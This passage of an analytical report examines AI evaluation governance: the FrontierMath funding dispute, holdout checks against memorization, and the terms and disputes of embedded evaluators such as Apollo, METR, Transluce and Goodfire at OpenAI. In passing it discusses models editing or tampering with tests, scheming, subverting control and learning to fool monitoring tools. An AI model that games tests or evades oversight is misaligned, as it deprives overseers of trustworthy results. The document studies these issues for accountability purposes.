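FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, became controversial over its funding and its rule on training. OpenAI paid for the benchmark, but Epoch AI disclosed this only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a surprisingly high score for its o3 model. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. Tamay Besiroglu, then at Epoch AI, acknowledged that the group should have been more open. He said OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions and had agreed verbally not to train on them. Epoch AI was also withholding some problems as a check.

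Besiroglu later co-founded Mechanize, which sells training environments. The move shows how easily the skills used to build evaluations carry over to building training environments, though it isn't evidence of anything improper.

Even if OpenAI kept its promise, it could still have used scores on the problems to choose between versions of a model, or to find the subjects where a model failed and prepare training material on them. A useful agreement would have to specify whether these uses are allowed.

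Holding problems back is a good check against memorization, but a fairly insensitive one. Suppose the company has seen 250 problems and the evaluator has kept back 50, and a model that hadn't memorized any of them would solve a quarter of each set. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about 13 percentage points between the two scores, so memorization that produced a smaller gap would be hard to prove. Training on imitations of the problems wouldn't produce a gap at all, because it would raise both scores.

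The same check would work for the editable-tests task. An evaluator could give the company some folders, withhold others, and compare how often the model tampers with the tests in each set. Much more tampering in the withheld folders would suggest that the model had learned to leave tests alone in the folders it had seen, but not in general.

### Refusing work and refusing customers

Apollo promises never to actively train models for catastrophically dangerous behaviour. This promise is firm but much narrower than a refusal to do capability work. It would presumably allow Apollo to train a small model to edit its tests, in order to study that behaviour, or to train a model to program better. Apollo also promises to run an experiment only if the benefits "clearly outweigh the harms". The harms could include a gain in capability, but Apollo itself judges whether the benefits outweigh them.

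Neither Apollo's norms nor METR's description of itself includes a general refusal to do work that makes models more capable. Such a rule would be difficult to follow literally. It would bar an evaluator from telling a company that its grader accepts edited tests, because the company would repair the grader and might end up with a model that programs better. A narrower rule would be easier to follow, such as refusing to supply environments whose graders reward only success at the task.

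A developer can restrict its customers instead of its work, but an online exchange about an interpretability company, apparently Goodfire, shows why it might not want to. The company was exploring how to train models using what it can read inside them. Its representative promised that it would not work on self-improving superintelligence. A critic asked how this was compatible with serving the leading AI companies, which openly say they are trying to build such superintelligence.

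The representative thought those companies were unlikely to be major customers for the training methods. There are so few of them that each would demand exclusive rights, and a large enough deal would tempt the buyer to develop the methods itself. The methods would also be hard to add to a company's training without revealing how they work.

Even so, the representative would not rule them out as customers, and gave three reasons. The company might want to sell them tools for monitoring models in use, which the representative considered almost certainly harmless. If it ever found a good enough training method, the method would be useless unless somebody used it on the models that matter. And some methods, such as ways to reduce hallucination, might help with alignment while producing a small, limited gain in capability. The representative did accept that before helping with frontier training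 runs, the company would need a convincing way to stop a model from learning to fool the tool meant to check it.

The second reason is strong, because a safety method can't make the most capable models safer if it never reaches them. A blanket ban on leading companies would therefore also prevent the best outcome. But the third reason is permissive, since almost any seller can describe a capability gain as small. The Wikipedia-navigation environment was also a product for reducing hallucination.

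The critic was not convinced that Goodfire could make money without frontier developers, and expected one of them to buy it eventually. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire did start working inside OpenAI, but as one of the outside groups that assess its models.

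### The terms for embedded evaluators

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had this access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised something similar in September.

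OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first assessors. Apollo is investigating whether models try to subvert the people and systems that control them. METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Goodfire is studying the models' internal workings.

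Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public account of the conditions. Transluce's staff get six weeks of access to a handful of models and many past transcripts. OpenAI must approve each person and decides whether to grant requests for more access. It covers computing costs, devices and desks but pays no fee. Transluce writes its own report, but OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. At least one of the models Transluce will examine is used only inside OpenAI, and Transluce can't publish results on such models. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the complete report.

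Apollo negotiated slightly different terms, which Mowshowitz quotes. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned in conversation with an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

These terms are mostly about what evaluators may tell the public. Transluce's summary doesn't cover whether OpenAI may train on the tests Transluce brings with it, or on the results. Goodfire's terms are more explicit about how its findings will be used. They are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, and the work includes debugging training runs. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's work is also closer to capability work than the other three assessments,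 because a training run with fewer faults usually produces a better model.

Transluce's review could have a similar effect on a smaller scale. If it found that one of OpenAI's tests for reward hacking misses a way of editing test files, OpenAI, which sees the report before the public does, could repair every training environment with the same weakness. If the evidence came from an internal model, the public might never learn of the finding.

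Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix the problems assessors find before they are published. This is reasonable when attackers could use a report to get past a safeguard. The delay also means that the company can benefit from a finding before the public can.

Much of the criticism has been about assessors' access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo's staff can talk freely only with employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches them, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Von Arx thinks interviews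 matter because employees can point out what evaluators are missing.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

Within three weeks, Apollo and OpenAI were in dispute over the scope of the assessment. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted it as "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the original plan, in which a team of six would spend four months examining training, evaluations and internal use. OpenAI called Meinke's complaint a mischaracterization. Nightingale's researchers told EconoTimes that the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite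 conclusion (*Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

Apollo insisted on the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Without that right, it might have had to choose between leaving and staying silent. But publicity is Apollo's only way to press OpenAI for wider access, which OpenAI has no obligation to grant.

### Do evaluators depend on the companies they assess?

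One critic of the field argues that evaluators are not independent even when they take no money. AI companies decide whether and when an evaluator gets access, and what it must keep secret. Many evaluators used to work at those companies, have friends there or might want a job there later. The critic also reports that insiders say they can't criticize a company without risking their access. In the critic's view, evaluators do free testing for AI companies and help them look responsible.

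In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR acknowledges that its work relies on good relationships with companies and that this affected the project. It let participants withdraw silently, set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, and sometimes refrained from making unflattering claims. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but readers can't tell how much more critical the report would have been if METR hadn't depended on those relationships.

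METR lists 15 model evaluations, 12 of which it carried out in partnership with the developers. The three it did without any company involvement were of Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. METR can test any model after its release, but it needs the developer's permission to test one beforehand.

Defenders of evaluators reply that AI expertise is rare, so people will move between companies and the groups that check them, as they do between banks and financial regulators. They would rather judge evaluators by their actions than by their personal ties. METR published its view that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold, and it found weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. Apollo complained publicly about its access less than a month after starting work. Evaluators clearly can embarrass the companies they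 rely on, though readers can't tell from these examples what the evaluators chose to leave out.

Apollo also has a potential non-financial conflict of interest. It worked with OpenAI to stress-test training meant to prevent scheming, and it is now assessing whether OpenAI's training gives models a reason to subvert control. Auditors call this a self-review problem. People find it hard to criticize work they took part in. However, few other outsiders know that training as well as Apollo does.

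The critic also objects that evaluations achieve little unless a law requires companies to act on them. In the critic's view, testing also makes outsiders show that a model is dangerous, when the company should have to show that it is safe. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* states that METR never meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

MINT Research cites AVERI's point that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires signatories to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. Defenders add that lawmakers can more easily require outside testing if competent testers already exist. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to confirm or refute. This returns part of the burden to the company. Apollo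 also warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

Commercial evaluators can have a more direct conflict of interest. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2024) criticizes the financial incentives of private evaluators such as Scale AI, and argues that their evaluations can be biased even when they act in good faith. Scale AI has also sold training data to AI companies. A company that sells both evaluations and training data has a reason to publish tests on which models do badly, because low scores help it sell data for improving them.

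An evaluator that needs a company's permission to see its next model is also poorly placed to demand that the company not train on its tests, and even less able to accuse it of having done so. A law could guarantee evaluators access, so that a company couldn't withdraw it in response. It could also require companies to record which outside tests they have used in training and let an inspector check the records. These measures would make the informal request in RE-Bench much easier to enforce.
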